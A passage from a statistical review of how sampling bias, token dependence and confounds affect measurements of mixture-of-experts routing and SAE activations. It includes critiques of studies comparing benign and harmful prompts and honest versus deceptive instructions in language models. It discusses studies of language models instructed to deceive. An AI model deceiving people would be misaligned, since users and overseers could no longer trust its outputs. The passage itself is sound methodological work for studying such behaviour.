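Specialisation is still hard to measure on real text, and Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, find that even the more precise recent measures are difficult to interpret. Some researchers modify the JSD to make its values easier to compare. Bandarkar and colleagues, who compared routing between languages, used

$$\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)}{\ln K - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(P)+H(Q)\right)}$$

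The denominator is the JSD's entropy formula with the entropy of the average distribution replaced by its maximum possible value, $\ln K$. The denominator is therefore at least as large as the JSD, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1.

The ratio behaves strangely when there is nothing to find. Take two samples of $n$ tokens from a layer that uses its experts equally, with one expert per token. Chance makes the JSD about $(K-1)/4n$. The true entropy is $\ln K$, but each plug-in entropy is too low by about $(K-1)/2n$, and that shortfall is the whole of the denominator. The result is

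$$\frac{(K-1)/4n}{(K-1)/2n} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The sample size cancels. With 128 experts, the exact averages are:

| Tokens a side | JSD | Denominator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.594 | 1.956 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.195 | 0.368 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0032 | 0.50 |

An analyst with 20,000 tokens per condition would measure a difference of half the maximum between two identical conditions, and collecting more tokens wouldn't reduce it.

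This result doesn't apply directly to the measure used by Bandarkar and colleagues, who averaged router probabilities instead of counting experts. With averaged probabilities, the ratio tends to one half only if the router's long-run average is exactly even, which is unlikely in a trained model. Otherwise, as the data grow, the denominator approaches a positive value while the chance JSD keeps shrinking, so the ratio goes to zero. The same happens with counts when routing is uneven. In the earlier example where eight experts handle 90% of the tokens, the ratio is about 0.03 with 200 tokens a side.

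Chance can therefore inflate the ratio most in layers where average routing is close to even. In Bandarkar and colleagues' results, those are most likely the early layers, where entropy is highest. These layers form the left side of their U-shaped curve of differences from English, and some of the height there could come from dividing small chance differences by a small number. They computed a ratio for each pair of sentences and then averaged the ratios, which reduces noise in the curve but doesn't remove the bias.

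Their other results make it unlikely that the U-shape is mainly an artefact. The differences between specialised and general text show the opposite pattern, peaking in the middle layers, but a fault in the measure should have affected both comparisons in the same direction. They also found that languages the model understands poorly differ most from English in the middle layers. Routing varied least from token to token in those languages, so they should have less chance error, which should make them look more like English.

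Dividing by entropy also gives layers with concentrated routing a lower maximum. If two conditions use separate halves of 128 experts, 64 each, the JSD is $\ln 2$, the denominator is $\ln 2$ and the ratio is 1. If they use separate sets of only 8 experts each, they still share no experts and the JSD is still $\ln 2$, but the denominator is $\ln 16$ and the ratio is 0.25. This lower maximum would make the right-hand side of the U look smaller than it should.

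*Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) describes a similar problem in how researchers score algorithms that sort objects into groups. The usual score divides by an average of two entropies, one of them from the algorithm's own output, and this can change which algorithm appears best. The paper instead divides by the entropy of the correct grouping alone, which is the same for every algorithm. A routing study could likewise divide every language's JSD at a given layer by one number calculated from English. Languages would then be comparable within a layer, though layers might still not be comparable with each other.

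A permutation baseline is harder to build for this design. The natural shuffle swaps the two language labels within a sentence pair, but this leaves the JSD unchanged because it is symmetric. Comparing two independently written English versions of each sentence would give a more useful baseline, since it would show how much routing varies when language and meaning stay the same.

### Taking the square root

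*A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* reports the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the JSD. For the study, a small English–German model was trained with eight experts per routed layer, and the router's probabilities were recorded at one target word in each of 12,000 sentences. The target words belonged to three categories: lexical (mostly irregular forms), grammatical (such as regular past tenses) and syntactic (such as conjunctions).

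Taking the square root enlarges small values, so a bias of 0.01 nats (1.4% of the maximum JSD) becomes a distance of 0.1 (12% of the maximum distance).

The distances between the three categories were 0.079, 0.115 and 0.122, which give 0.006, 0.013 and 0.015 nats when squared. The bias was much smaller than the 0.01 nats that would be enough to account for most of what the study found. The researchers shuffled the category labels 1,000 times and computed the mutual information between category and expert, which averaged between 0.0001 and 0.0004 nats depending on the layer. That corresponds to a chance distance of roughly 0.01 to 0.02 between two categories.

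To correct a Jensen-Shannon distance, researchers should subtract the bias from the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) before taking the square root. If the true JSD is zero, a bias of 0.01 raises the distance from 0 to 0.1. If the true JSD is 0.04, the same bias raises the distance only from 0.2 to 0.224, so subtracting 0.1 would remove far too much. Some corrected JSDs will be negative and have no real square root, which is a good reason to report the JSD as well.

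The shuffled labels test only against chance. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* also includes a model whose router stayed at its random starting values while everything else was trained. Its mutual information at layer 5 was 0.0274, about a quarter of the 0.1148 in the fully trained model. That part of the association was far above chance but didn't depend on training the router.

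The shuffle also treated every sentence as independent, although the target words repeat. The paper lists five sets of 17 to 46 different target words each, and one set spreads 21 conjunctions over 3,000 sentences. If routing depended only on the target word and there were 300 different words in all, the chance values would be about forty times higher, roughly 0.012 at layer 5 and 0.004 at layer 7. The observed values, 0.1148 and 0.0207, would still be larger, but by a factor of five to ten instead of several hundred.

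## Safe and unsafe prompts in Mixtral: ten prompts are not thousands of tokens

Md Nurul Absar Siddiky, who wrote *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, compared how Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct routes 10 benign and 10 harmful prompts. For each prompt, Siddiky counted how often the router selected each expert in a layer and divided by the layer's total number of selections. Mixtral has 32 layers of eight experts, giving 256 layer-expert pairs with an average share of 0.125. Siddiky then averaged the shares over the 10 prompts in each group and subtracted the benign average from the harmful one.

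A pair counted as preferring one group if the gap was at least 0.05 and that group's average share was at least 0.08. By this rule, 22 pairs preferred benign prompts, 18 preferred harmful prompts, and the other 216 were shared. Siddiky chose both thresholds after inspecting the data, to isolate a small set of pairs with visibly large gaps.

Siddiky describes the rule as a heuristic filter rather than a statistically optimised classifier, and stresses that the two groups remain close overall. Siddiky concludes that safety-relevant routing is "subtle, depth-dependent, and distributed". A follow-up intervention on some of the labelled experts changed how often the model refused harmful requests, which Siddiky treats as preliminary causal evidence.

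The paper has no permutation baseline, so readers can't tell how many of the 40 pairs would have passed the same rule if the router treated both kinds of prompt alike. The near balance between 22 and 18 doesn't help, because the shares in each layer always add up to 1, and if one expert gains share under harmful prompts, others must lose it.

### How many pairs chance would flag

Suppose first that the router uses all eight experts equally and that tokens are independent. The router picks two experts per token, so a given expert handles a token with probability 1/4. Over a prompt of $T$ tokens, the number it handles has a variance of $\tfrac{3}{16}T$. Dividing by the $2T$ choices gives a share with a variance of $3/(64T)$. Averaging ten prompts divides this by 10, and subtracting two independent averages doubles it:

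$$\text{variance of the gap} = \frac{3}{320\,T}$$

For prompts of 20 tokens, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.022, so 0.05 is 2.3 standard deviations from zero. Under a normal approximation, 2.1% of gaps are at least that far from zero, or about 5 of the 256 pairs. For prompts of 10 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.031 and the expected number is about 26 pairs. Both estimates are slightly too low because counts are whole numbers and the rule includes gaps of exactly 0.05. Correcting for this gives about 6 and 31 pairs.

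The result depends heavily on prompt length, which the paper doesn't state. With 50 independent tokens per prompt, only about one study in thirteen would flag a pair by chance. With eight or nine, a single study would flag about 40 pairs by chance.

Mixtral's routing isn't perfectly even. The busiest expert in a layer averaged a share of 0.24 in Siddiky's benign group. But an invented layer with shares from 0.02 to 0.24 gives nearly the same answers as even routing, about 6 and 27. The minimum share of 0.08 hardly matters either, since a gap of 0.05 nearly always comes with a share above 0.08 in one of the groups. In the actual data, the minimum excluded none of the pairs with a large enough gap.

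An analyst who chooses the threshold by eye can easily mistake chance gaps for real differences. With 20 independent tokens per prompt and no real difference between safe and unsafe prompts, the largest of the 256 gaps would typically be about 0.065. Sorting the pairs by gap would always put some at the top that looked well separated.

### Tokens that repeat their neighbour's expert

Tokens in a prompt aren't independent. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024), the paper that introduced the model, reports how often consecutive tokens use the same expert at the first layer (layer 0), a middle layer and the last layer, for eight kinds of text, including Wikipedia, computer code and novels.

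| | Random routing | Layer 0 | Layer 15 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same first-choice expert | 12.5% | 13.6–14.9% | 23.6–28.4% | 19.7–26.3% |
| At least one expert in common | about 46% | 44.9–49.9% | 61.6–67.0% | 44.5–53.6% |

The 46% is the chance that two random pairs of experts share at least one expert, $1 - \tfrac{6}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}$. Routing in the first layer is close to random by this measure, but in layer 15 a token is about twice as likely as chance to have the same first-choice expert as its neighbour.

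These rates give a correlation between neighbouring tokens, which is 0 if repeats occur at the chance rate and 1 if every token repeats its neighbour's expert. If routing is even, the correlation is (repeat rate − 0.125) / 0.875. Its average over the eight kinds of text is 0.02 for layer 0, 0.16 for layer 15 and 0.12 for layer 31. The true correlations are probably a little lower, because a popular expert follows itself by chance more often than it would under even routing.

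### The design effect

Medical researchers have the same problem when they survey patients from a few clinics, because patients at one clinic tend to be alike. They correct for it with the design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of an average.

Suppose a prompt has $m$ tokens. For each token, write 1 if a given expert handles it and 0 if not, let $v$ be the variance of that number, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two tokens in the same prompt. The variance of the total is the sum of the $m$ separate variances plus a covariance of $rv$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of tokens, or $mv + m(m-1)rv$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the average:

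$$\frac{v}{m}\left[1+(m-1)r\right]$$

Independent tokens would give a variance of $v/m$, so the design effect is $1+(m-1)r$. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives the same formula and defines $r$ as the variance between clusters divided by the sum of the variances between and within clusters. The formula assumes equal cluster sizes.

The effective sample size is the number of tokens divided by the design effect. For prompts of 20 tokens with $r = 0.1$, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, so each prompt carries as much information as 6.9 independent tokens. Ten such prompts contain 200 tokens but have an effective sample size of only 69. If the prompts were 100 tokens long, the design effect would be 10.9, and the effective sample size of all 1,000 tokens would be 92. No matter its length, a prompt carries no more information than $1/r$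 independent tokens, which here is 10.

*Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case in which all the patients in a clinic are identical. Measuring more than one patient per clinic then adds no information, so the effective sample size is the number of clinics. For Mixtral, with prompts as the clinics and tokens as the patients, that would be ten observations per condition.

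The next table shows how many of the 256 pairs would pass the 0.05 rule by chance, again assuming even routing.

| Tokens per prompt | $r=0$ | $r=0.05$ | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 51 | 67 | 91 |
| 20 | 6 | 27 | 48 | 78 |
| 100 | 0 | 9 | 31 | 67 |

Even small correlations greatly increase the expected number of false labels. At 20 tokens per prompt, an $r$ of 0.05 raises it from 6 to 27, and an $r$ of about 0.08 raises it to 40, the number in the study.

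In the formula, $r$ is the average correlation over all pairs of tokens in a prompt. The 0.16 from layer 15 is the correlation between neighbouring tokens only, so it shouldn't be used as $r$ without further evidence. If the correlation fades quickly with distance (0.16 for neighbours, $0.16^2$ for tokens two apart, and so on), the design effect for 20 tokens is about 1.36. If it stays at 0.16 across the whole prompt, the design effect is 4.04. If every layer behaved like layer 15, we would expect about 14 pairs to be flagged by chance in the first case and 67 in the second.

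A prompt's topic could keep the correlation high from beginning to end, because it affects words throughout the prompt. The rate at which neighbouring tokens share experts doesn't measure the strength of this effect, so the analyst has to measure how much whole prompts differ.

### A rough estimate from the study's own figures

Some of Siddiky's summary figures are indirect evidence of this. The paper ranks the 256 pairs by share and reports how many of the top pairs are needed to cover 80% of the total. A single benign prompt needs 151 pairs on average, but 176 are needed when the shares are first averaged over all ten benign prompts. For harmful prompts the figures are 154 and 174. Averaging makes routing look more even because each prompt is routed to some experts more than the other prompts are, and these differences partly cancel.

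The amount of flattening gives an estimate of how large the peculiarities are. If the shares follow either a normal or a gamma distribution (a similar curve with a longer right tail), the figures imply that an expert's share varies between prompts in the same group with a standard deviation of about 0.05 to 0.06. Each prompt then provides roughly as much information about the share as 11 to 18 independent tokens. The gap between two averages of ten prompts would have a standard deviation of about 0.025, and about 10 to 16 pairs would be flagged by chance.

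This calculation is rough, and the number would be higher if some experts vary between prompts much more than others. But it suggests that chance alone doesn't account for all 40 pairs, and that a quarter or more of the labels could be false, with no way of telling which. By the same reasoning, about 20 to 25 prompts per group would reduce the expected number of false labels to one.

The differences in concentration between the groups are harder to interpret. Siddiky measures concentration by the effective number of experts, $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the group's average shares, and finds that harmful prompts spread their routing slightly more widely than benign ones. The effective number is 6.87 for harmful prompts and 6.74 for benign ones over all 32 layers, and the gap is larger in the last eight layers, at 7.09 and 6.80.

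As in the earlier calculations, small samples make the entropy estimate too low. With even routing and ten prompts, each equivalent to $n$ independent tokens, the shortfall is about $0.15/n$ nats. If each benign prompt were equivalent to 5 tokens and each harmful prompt to 15, this alone would create a difference of 0.02 nats, as large as the measured difference over all layers and about half the measured difference over the last eight layers. Routing would also look more even for harmful prompts if they covered a wider range of topics, because averaging over more varied prompts flattens the distribution further.

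### Shuffling prompts instead of tokens

A permutation test would avoid most of these assumptions, but only if the analyst shuffles whole prompts rather than individual tokens. If the analyst pools the tokens from all 20 prompts and splits them at random into two groups, each group contains tokens from every topic. The gaps between the shuffled groups then vary only as much as they would if the tokens were independent.

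With 20 tokens per prompt and $r = 0.1$, token shuffling produces gaps with a standard deviation of 0.022, but the true standard deviation is 0.037. A gap of 0.05 then gets a p-value of about 0.02 when it should get about 0.17. If the groups didn't differ, 25% of pairs would have p-values below 0.05, which is 64 of the 256 pairs instead of 13. Longer prompts make the error worse, and with 100 tokens each, 55% of pairs would appear significant.

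Shuffling whole prompts solves this problem. The analyst keeps each prompt's counts for all 32 layers together and shuffles only the benign and harmful labels, so the shuffled groups contain the same kind of dependence as the real ones. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this whole-block exchangeability, in which each set of related observations moves as a unit and keeps its internal order. *Multi-level block permutation* finds that shuffling in blocks controls false positives even when observations are strongly dependent. The test loses some power because there are fewer ways to shuffle.

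Twenty prompts are enough to make the test useful. There are 184,756 ways to label ten of them as harmful, and a computer can try them all instead of drawing shuffles at random. The analyst would count the pairs with a gap of at least 0.05 under each labelling, and the p-value would be the fraction of labellings whose count reaches 40. Swapping the two labels leaves this count unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.00001.

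Siddiky chose the 0.05 threshold with the real labels in view, so it may suit the real labelling better than the shuffled ones. A statistic with no threshold, such as the sum of the 256 squared gaps, could avoid this advantage. Using a single statistic for the whole model also avoids the need to correct for 256 separate tests.

Prompt shuffling also has limits. *Analyzing nested experimental designs* presents a test that shuffles the labels of whole clusters, and notes that the test assumes the labels were assigned to clusters at random. The test can also be sensitive to unequal variances when there are very few clusters. If the harmful prompts were shorter or more varied than the benign ones, their shares would vary more, although having ten prompts in each group reduces the risk.

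Recording only one token per prompt, as in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, also avoids dependence between tokens from the same prompt, but it leaves most of the text unused.

The same study shows that the right unit of replication depends on the claim. It compared a model that learned English first and German gradually with one that received both languages mixed from the start. In the first mixed-language model, routing at layer 5 depended much more on word category in English than in German (mutual information of 0.65 versus 0.11). When the researchers trained a second mixed-language model from a different random start, the pattern reversed (0.08 for English, 0.21 for German). The 12,000 test sentences were enough to measure one model precisely, but not to estimate how much the result would change with another training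 run. For claims about a training method, the unit of replication is the trained model. Siddiky's claims concern Mixtral itself, so the right unit is the prompt.

### Topic and task

Even if prompt shuffling gave a tiny p-value, intent might not be the cause of the difference in routing. Harmful prompts often differ in topic from benign ones, and whether researchers find that topic affects routing in Mixtral depends partly on how they look for it.

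Jiang and colleagues compared expert shares across large collections of text and were surprised to find no obvious pattern by topic. The shares were very similar for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The only exception was a set of artificially generated mathematics problems, which differed slightly. Routing seemed to follow syntax more than subject. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did indentation tokens.

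Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, used more controlled comparisons and found that meaning also affects routing. They took about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, such as "carry" in "you must carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They asked the model to define the word as used in the sentence, wrote the start of its answer, and recorded which experts the model used where the answer repeated the word. The wording around the recorded word was therefore the same whatever its sense, and the main difference was the sentence earlier in the prompt.

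To compare models with different numbers of experts, Olson and colleagues corrected the overlap for chance. If a router picks $k$ of $N$ experts, two random selections share $k^2/N$ on average. Their score is

$$\frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

where $o$ is the number of experts in common. For Mixtral, chance gives half an expert in common, so an average overlap of 1.5 experts scores 0.67. The formula assumes even routing, so popular experts will make all scores somewhat too high. This matters little here because it affects pairs with the same sense and pairs with different senses alike.

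In all six models, including Mixtral 8x7B, overlap was higher when the word kept its sense (p < 0.001, averaged over layers). The difference was generally largest in the middle layers. A second experiment kept the sentence fixed and changed the word. In "My last show was glorious!", for example, "glorious" was replaced with either "splendid", which has a similar meaning, or "notable", which has a different one. On average across the dataset, replacements with the same meaning changed the experts less than replacements with a different meaning, and this difference was also significant in all six models.

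These findings are compatible with the earlier Mixtral findings. The effects of word sense were small, and averages over thousands of documents can be similar even when individual passages differ. But a study with ten prompts per group has much less text to average over. If three of the harmful prompts are about computer security and none of the benign ones are, security vocabulary makes up nearly a third of one group.

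The type of task can have a much larger effect. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) recorded OLMoE's routing on 80 prompts, 20 each for coding, mathematics, stories and factual questions. The similarity between two prompts' expert shares, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions, averaged 0.84 within a category and 0.62 across categories. A classifier given only the shares identified the category of held-out prompts 92.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. None of the categories concerned safety, so a study that compared benign coding tasks with requests for harmful advice could find a large difference that came only from the task.

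Avinash also used a permutation baseline, but it shuffled expert assignments within each layer instead of the prompts' category labels. This tests whether routing has any structure. To test whether routing differs between the categories, the analyst would need to shuffle the labels of whole prompts. The classifier is better evidence on that point, because it was tested on prompts left out of its training.

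### Length and fixed text

Siddiky averaged the shares prompt by prompt, which stops long prompts from dominating a group. If every token is routed according to the same probabilities, this also keeps length alone from biasing the average gap. But chat models usually receive each prompt inside a fixed template, which makes up a larger fraction of the input when the prompt is short.

Suppose the template adds 8 tokens, and one expert has a share of 0.4 on those tokens and 0.1 on all others. In a prompt with 10 tokens of its own, the expert's overall share is $(8 \times 0.4 + 10 \times 0.1)/18 = 0.23$. In a prompt with 40 tokens of its own, it is $(8 \times 0.4 + 40 \times 0.1)/48 = 0.15$. The gap of 0.08 exceeds the 0.05 threshold, even though the expert's share on the prompts' own tokens is 0.1 in both cases.

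A permutation test can't correct for this or other confounds. The analyst could leave out the template tokens, or record the same number of tokens from every prompt. The second option still leaves differences in sentence structure. Since routing in Mixtral follows syntax, a group of "How do I...?" questions could be routed differently from a group of commands on the same topics. The paper doesn't give the texts or lengths of its prompts, so readers can't check any of these explanations.

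### Matched prompts

The best way to control for topic and wording is to write prompts in pairs that differ only in intent. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests as benign ones while trying to keep the subject, the type of request and the sentence structure. For example, "Give me some plans to turn a city into ruins" became "Give me some plans to build a beautiful city". They computed the JSD between the router's probabilities for the two prompts, averaged over tokens and layers.

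| Comparison | Average JSD |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompt and its matched benign rewrite | 0.10 |
| Two random benign prompts | 0.23 |
| Two random harmful prompts | 0.24 |
| Coding request and harmful request | 0.52 |
| Translation request and harmful request | 0.71 |

(The values are presumably in bits, since 0.71 is above the maximum of 0.693 nats.)

Two harmful prompts on different subjects differed more than twice as much as a harmful prompt and its benign rewrite. Using coding requests as the benign group instead of matched rewrites would make the JSD about five times as large. The translation requests differed even more, which is unsurprising because they came from a collection of Cherokee and English sentences.

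Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the response and kept the request fixed. In three models, the JSD was 0.005 to 0.043 between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request, and 0.031 to 0.349 between refusals of different requests. They conclude that routing depends more on what a request is about than on its intent or on how the model responds.

Even with matched prompts, the 0.10 depends on more than intent. A rewrite has to change some words, and those words would affect routing even if the intent stayed the same. Much of the remaining text is identical, which lowers the JSD compared with random pairs that share almost no words. Some rewrites also change other things besides intent. One turns a request about interfering in a marriage into one about courting someone.

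It would also be useful to compare pairs of benign prompts that differ by about as many words as the matched pairs do. For example, "Give me some plans to build a beautiful city" could be paired with "Give me some plans to paint a small kitchen". If those pairs also had a JSD of about 0.10, there would be no evidence that intent had an effect beyond the change in vocabulary.

In a matched design, the pair is the unit of replication, and the analyst shuffles the labels within each pair. Ten pairs allow only 1,024 labellings, compared with 184,756 for unmatched prompts. The smallest possible p-value for a statistic that ignores direction is therefore 2/1,024, or about 0.002. But matching removes most of the variation due to topic, which makes a real effect of intent easier to detect with the same number of prompts.

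## Honest and deceptive instructions: distances between average activations

A routing share is an average in which each of the router's choices counts as 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. Long and colleagues averaged activations instead, to compare truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

The models judged statements from ten basic sets, which ranged from 164 sentences about animals to 31,960 factual claims. The main charts for Llama use 1,496 sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" and 4,450 claims on various subjects. At each layer, Long and colleagues averaged each SAE feature over all the statements in a set, giving one vector per instruction.

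They compared these vectors in three ways. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosine similarity depends only on their directions and is 1 when they point the same way. The overlap is the number of features active under both instructions divided by the number active under at least one.

The L2 distance between the truthful and deceptive averages peaked at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. In Llama, the cosine and overlap fell sharply over the layers before the peak. For truthful and neutral instructions, the cosine stayed above 0.95 and the overlap above 0.80 throughout. Long and colleagues conclude that they found "a stereotyped truth–lie reorientation rather than dataset-specific noise".

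The conditions are defined by the instruction, which the models didn't always follow. On simple affirmative statements, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% under the truthful instruction to 10% under the deceptive one. On the largest set, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 80% to 44%, so its "deceptive" average includes many cases where the model answered correctly.

### How chance adds to the distance

Let $\bar x$ be the average of $n_1$ activations from one condition and $\bar y$ the average of $n_2$ from the other. The true averages are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. In any single coordinate, the gap between $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ is correct on average, but it has a variance of $\sigma_1^2/n_1 + \sigma_2^2/n_2$, where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of that coordinate in the two conditions. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Adding up the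 coordinates gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar x-\bar y\|^2 = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1}{n_1} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_2}{n_2}$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, the trace of the covariance matrix, is the sum of the coordinates' variances, which equals the average squared distance of a single activation from its condition's average. *Representational models*, a paper on analysing brain recordings, also explains that the bias arises because noise terms are squared before they are added, so they can't cancel.

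The earlier formula for the JSD is a special case. If each token is a vector with a 1 in its expert's coordinate and 0s elsewhere, coordinate $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. Dividing by $8p_i$ and summing over the experts gives $(K-1)/8$ again.

Long and colleagues used the same statements under every instruction, which makes the bias smaller. A statement about Tokyo moves both averages in a similar direction, and that shared movement cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. With $n$ statements, the bias is

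$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_2-2\,\mathrm{tr}\,C}{n}$$

where $C$ is the covariance between a statement's activations under the two instructions. If both conditions have the same spread and the activations of a statement correlate at 0.8, pairing removes 80% of the bias in the squared distance.

The table shows roughly how far apart two averages would be by chance if the instruction had no effect. One unit is the typical distance between a single activation and its condition's average.

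| Statements per condition | Different statements | Same statements, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (invented) | 0.316 | 0.141 |
| 164 (animals) | 0.110 | 0.049 |
| 1,496 (cities) | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| 4,450 (assorted claims) | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| 31,960 (factual claims) | 0.008 | 0.004 |

The last row is slightly optimistic because the largest set contains a true and a false version of each fact, leaving only about 16,000 independent facts.

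Sampling bias therefore probably accounts for a small part of the distances Long and colleagues measured. The truthful–neutral comparison supports this, since it used the same number of statements and its curve stayed almost flat. Chance could produce the deceptive peak only if activations were far more variable under the deceptive instruction.

Sampling noise also lowers the cosine similarity, because it lengthens both vectors without aligning them. But with 1,496 different statements per condition, noise would lower the cosine from 1 to 0.95 only if $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ were about 79 times the squared length of the average vector. That is very unlikely for sentences built from one template.

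### The split-half distance

An analyst with fewer statements can remove the bias by splitting them into two halves, A and B, and computing the difference between the conditions separately in each. The estimate is the inner product of the two difference vectors, meaning that the analyst multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. If the true difference is $\delta$ and the errors are $e_A$ and $e_B$, then

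$$(\delta+e_A)\cdot(\delta+e_B) = \|\delta\|^2 + \delta\cdot e_B + e_A\cdot\delta + e_A\cdot e_B$$

The two errors are independent and average zero, so the last three terms also average zero. The ordinary squared distance instead includes the product of an error with itself, which is never negative.

Suppose three features have no true difference between the conditions. Half A gives differences of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and half B gives −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. Averaging the halves, then squaring and summing the results, gives 0.025, which looks like a small difference. The split-half estimate, which multiplies the halves feature by feature and sums the products, is $-0.06+0.02-0.01=-0.05$. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* notes that such estimates scatter symmetrically around zero when the true distance is zero, so about half will be negative.

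The result depends on how the statements are split, so analysts usually average over several splits. With paired statements, they can avoid splitting by averaging the inner products of the differences over every pair of different statements. This gives exactly the ordinary squared distance minus its estimated bias, $\mathrm{tr}\,S/n$, where $S$ is the sample covariance of the differences. The correction is unbiased for any distribution, but no such correction exists for the JSD, because a squared distance is a polynomial in the averages and entropy is not.

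The two halves must be independent, so an analyst should keep all activations for the same fact in the same half, whether the instruction was honest or deceptive and whether the statement was true or false.

Correcting the bias is most useful when some conditions are noisier than others. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns that unequal noise adds a different amount to each distance and can create a pattern that isn't in the underlying activity. For example, if a deceptive instruction made activations more variable without moving their average, the deceptive condition would seem further from neutral than the truthful condition. *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior* used a three-part version of the split to check that changes in noise level had not produced its results.

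### When one firing makes a feature active

The overlap measure is more sensitive to sample size. Long and colleagues counted a feature as active if its average activation over the statements exceeded 0.000001. With 4,450 statements, a feature that fires once with a strength of 0.0045 passes this threshold, so in practice a feature counts as active if it fires at least once.

If a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of statements, its chance of firing at least once in $n$ statements is $a = 1-(1-p)^n$. Suppose every feature has the same $p$ under both instructions, and the statements in the two conditions are different. The overlap is then about $a/(2-a)$:

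| Statements per condition | Fires on 1 in 1,000 | Fires on 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 164 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1,496 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 4,450 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| 31,960 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The instruction has no effect in this table, yet the overlap ranges from almost 0 to 1. Reusing the same statements raises the overlap, because a feature that responds to a rare word will probably fire under both instructions. Long and colleagues compare the instructions fairly in this respect, since each had the same number of statements. But an overlap of 0.5 on the animal sentences would mean something different from 0.5 on the factual claims.

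Very large samples hide real differences instead. A feature that fires on half of the statements under one instruction and 1% under the other will almost certainly fire at least once in each, so it counts as shared. Counting a feature as active only if it fires on at least, say, 5% of statements would make the measure depend much less on $n$. Measuring the overlap between two halves of the truthful condition would show how much disagreement arises by chance.

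### Plotting the features that differ most

Long and colleagues also looked for individual features that respond to deception. At each layer, they ranked the features by the gap between their average activations in the truthful and deceptive conditions, then plotted the activations of the top two on the same statements. At layers 16 and 32, the two conditions formed clusters with little overlap.

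Using the same data to choose features and display their gaps exaggerates those gaps, because the highest-ranked features tend to be ones whose gaps were widened by chance. If none of Gemma's 16,384 features truly differed between conditions, and all were independent and equally variable, the largest gap would still typically be about 4.1 standard errors. For Llama's 128,000 features, it would be about 4.5.

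How this looks on a plot depends on the number of statements. With 20 different statements per condition, a gap of 4.1 standard errors puts the two groups 1.3 standard deviations apart, which many readers would accept as a clear separation. With 4,450, it puts them only 0.09 standard deviations apart, and the groups would look identical. The almost complete separation that Long and colleagues found must therefore be real, although its size may be slightly exaggerated. Selecting the features on half of the statements and plotting them on the other half would remove the exaggeration. (Deciding how many of the other features truly differ means testing thousands of them at once, which is a separate problem.)

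### One wording per instruction

The study's more serious limitation is that it used only one wording for each instruction. The truthful prompt contains the words "honest", "truthful" and "correctly", which are replaced in the deceptive prompt by "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly". Every statement in a condition follows the same prompt, so a feature that simply responds to the word "dishonest" would be active throughout the deceptive condition and inactive in the truthful one. The most responsive features showed roughly this pattern.

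For a claim about deceptive instructions in general, the unit of replication is the wording. If an analyst tries $m$ wordings of each instruction on the same $n$ statements, the average squared distance becomes

$$\|\delta\|^2 + \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Omega}{m} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_d}{n}$$

where $\Omega$ is the covariance of the shifts caused by different wordings of the same instruction, and $\Sigma_d$ is the covariance of the differences between statements. With $m=1$, the middle term keeps its full size however many statements the analyst adds. Splitting the statements in half doesn't remove it either, because both halves contain the same wordings.

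If each condition has only one wording, a permutation test that shuffles labels between wordings always gives a p-value of 1, because swapping the two labels leaves the distance unchanged. The test needs at least four wordings per condition to give a p-value below 0.05, and the smallest possible p-value with four is 2/70, or about 0.03.

Jayabahu measured how far rewording an instruction moves activations in Llama-3.1-8B. The model played the game described earlier, in which it should tell a secret bit to allies and lie to rivals. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to lie, some more forceful than others, and ran 400 matched trials with each. The table shows the average distance from the reference version, as a fraction of the activation's length.

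| | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
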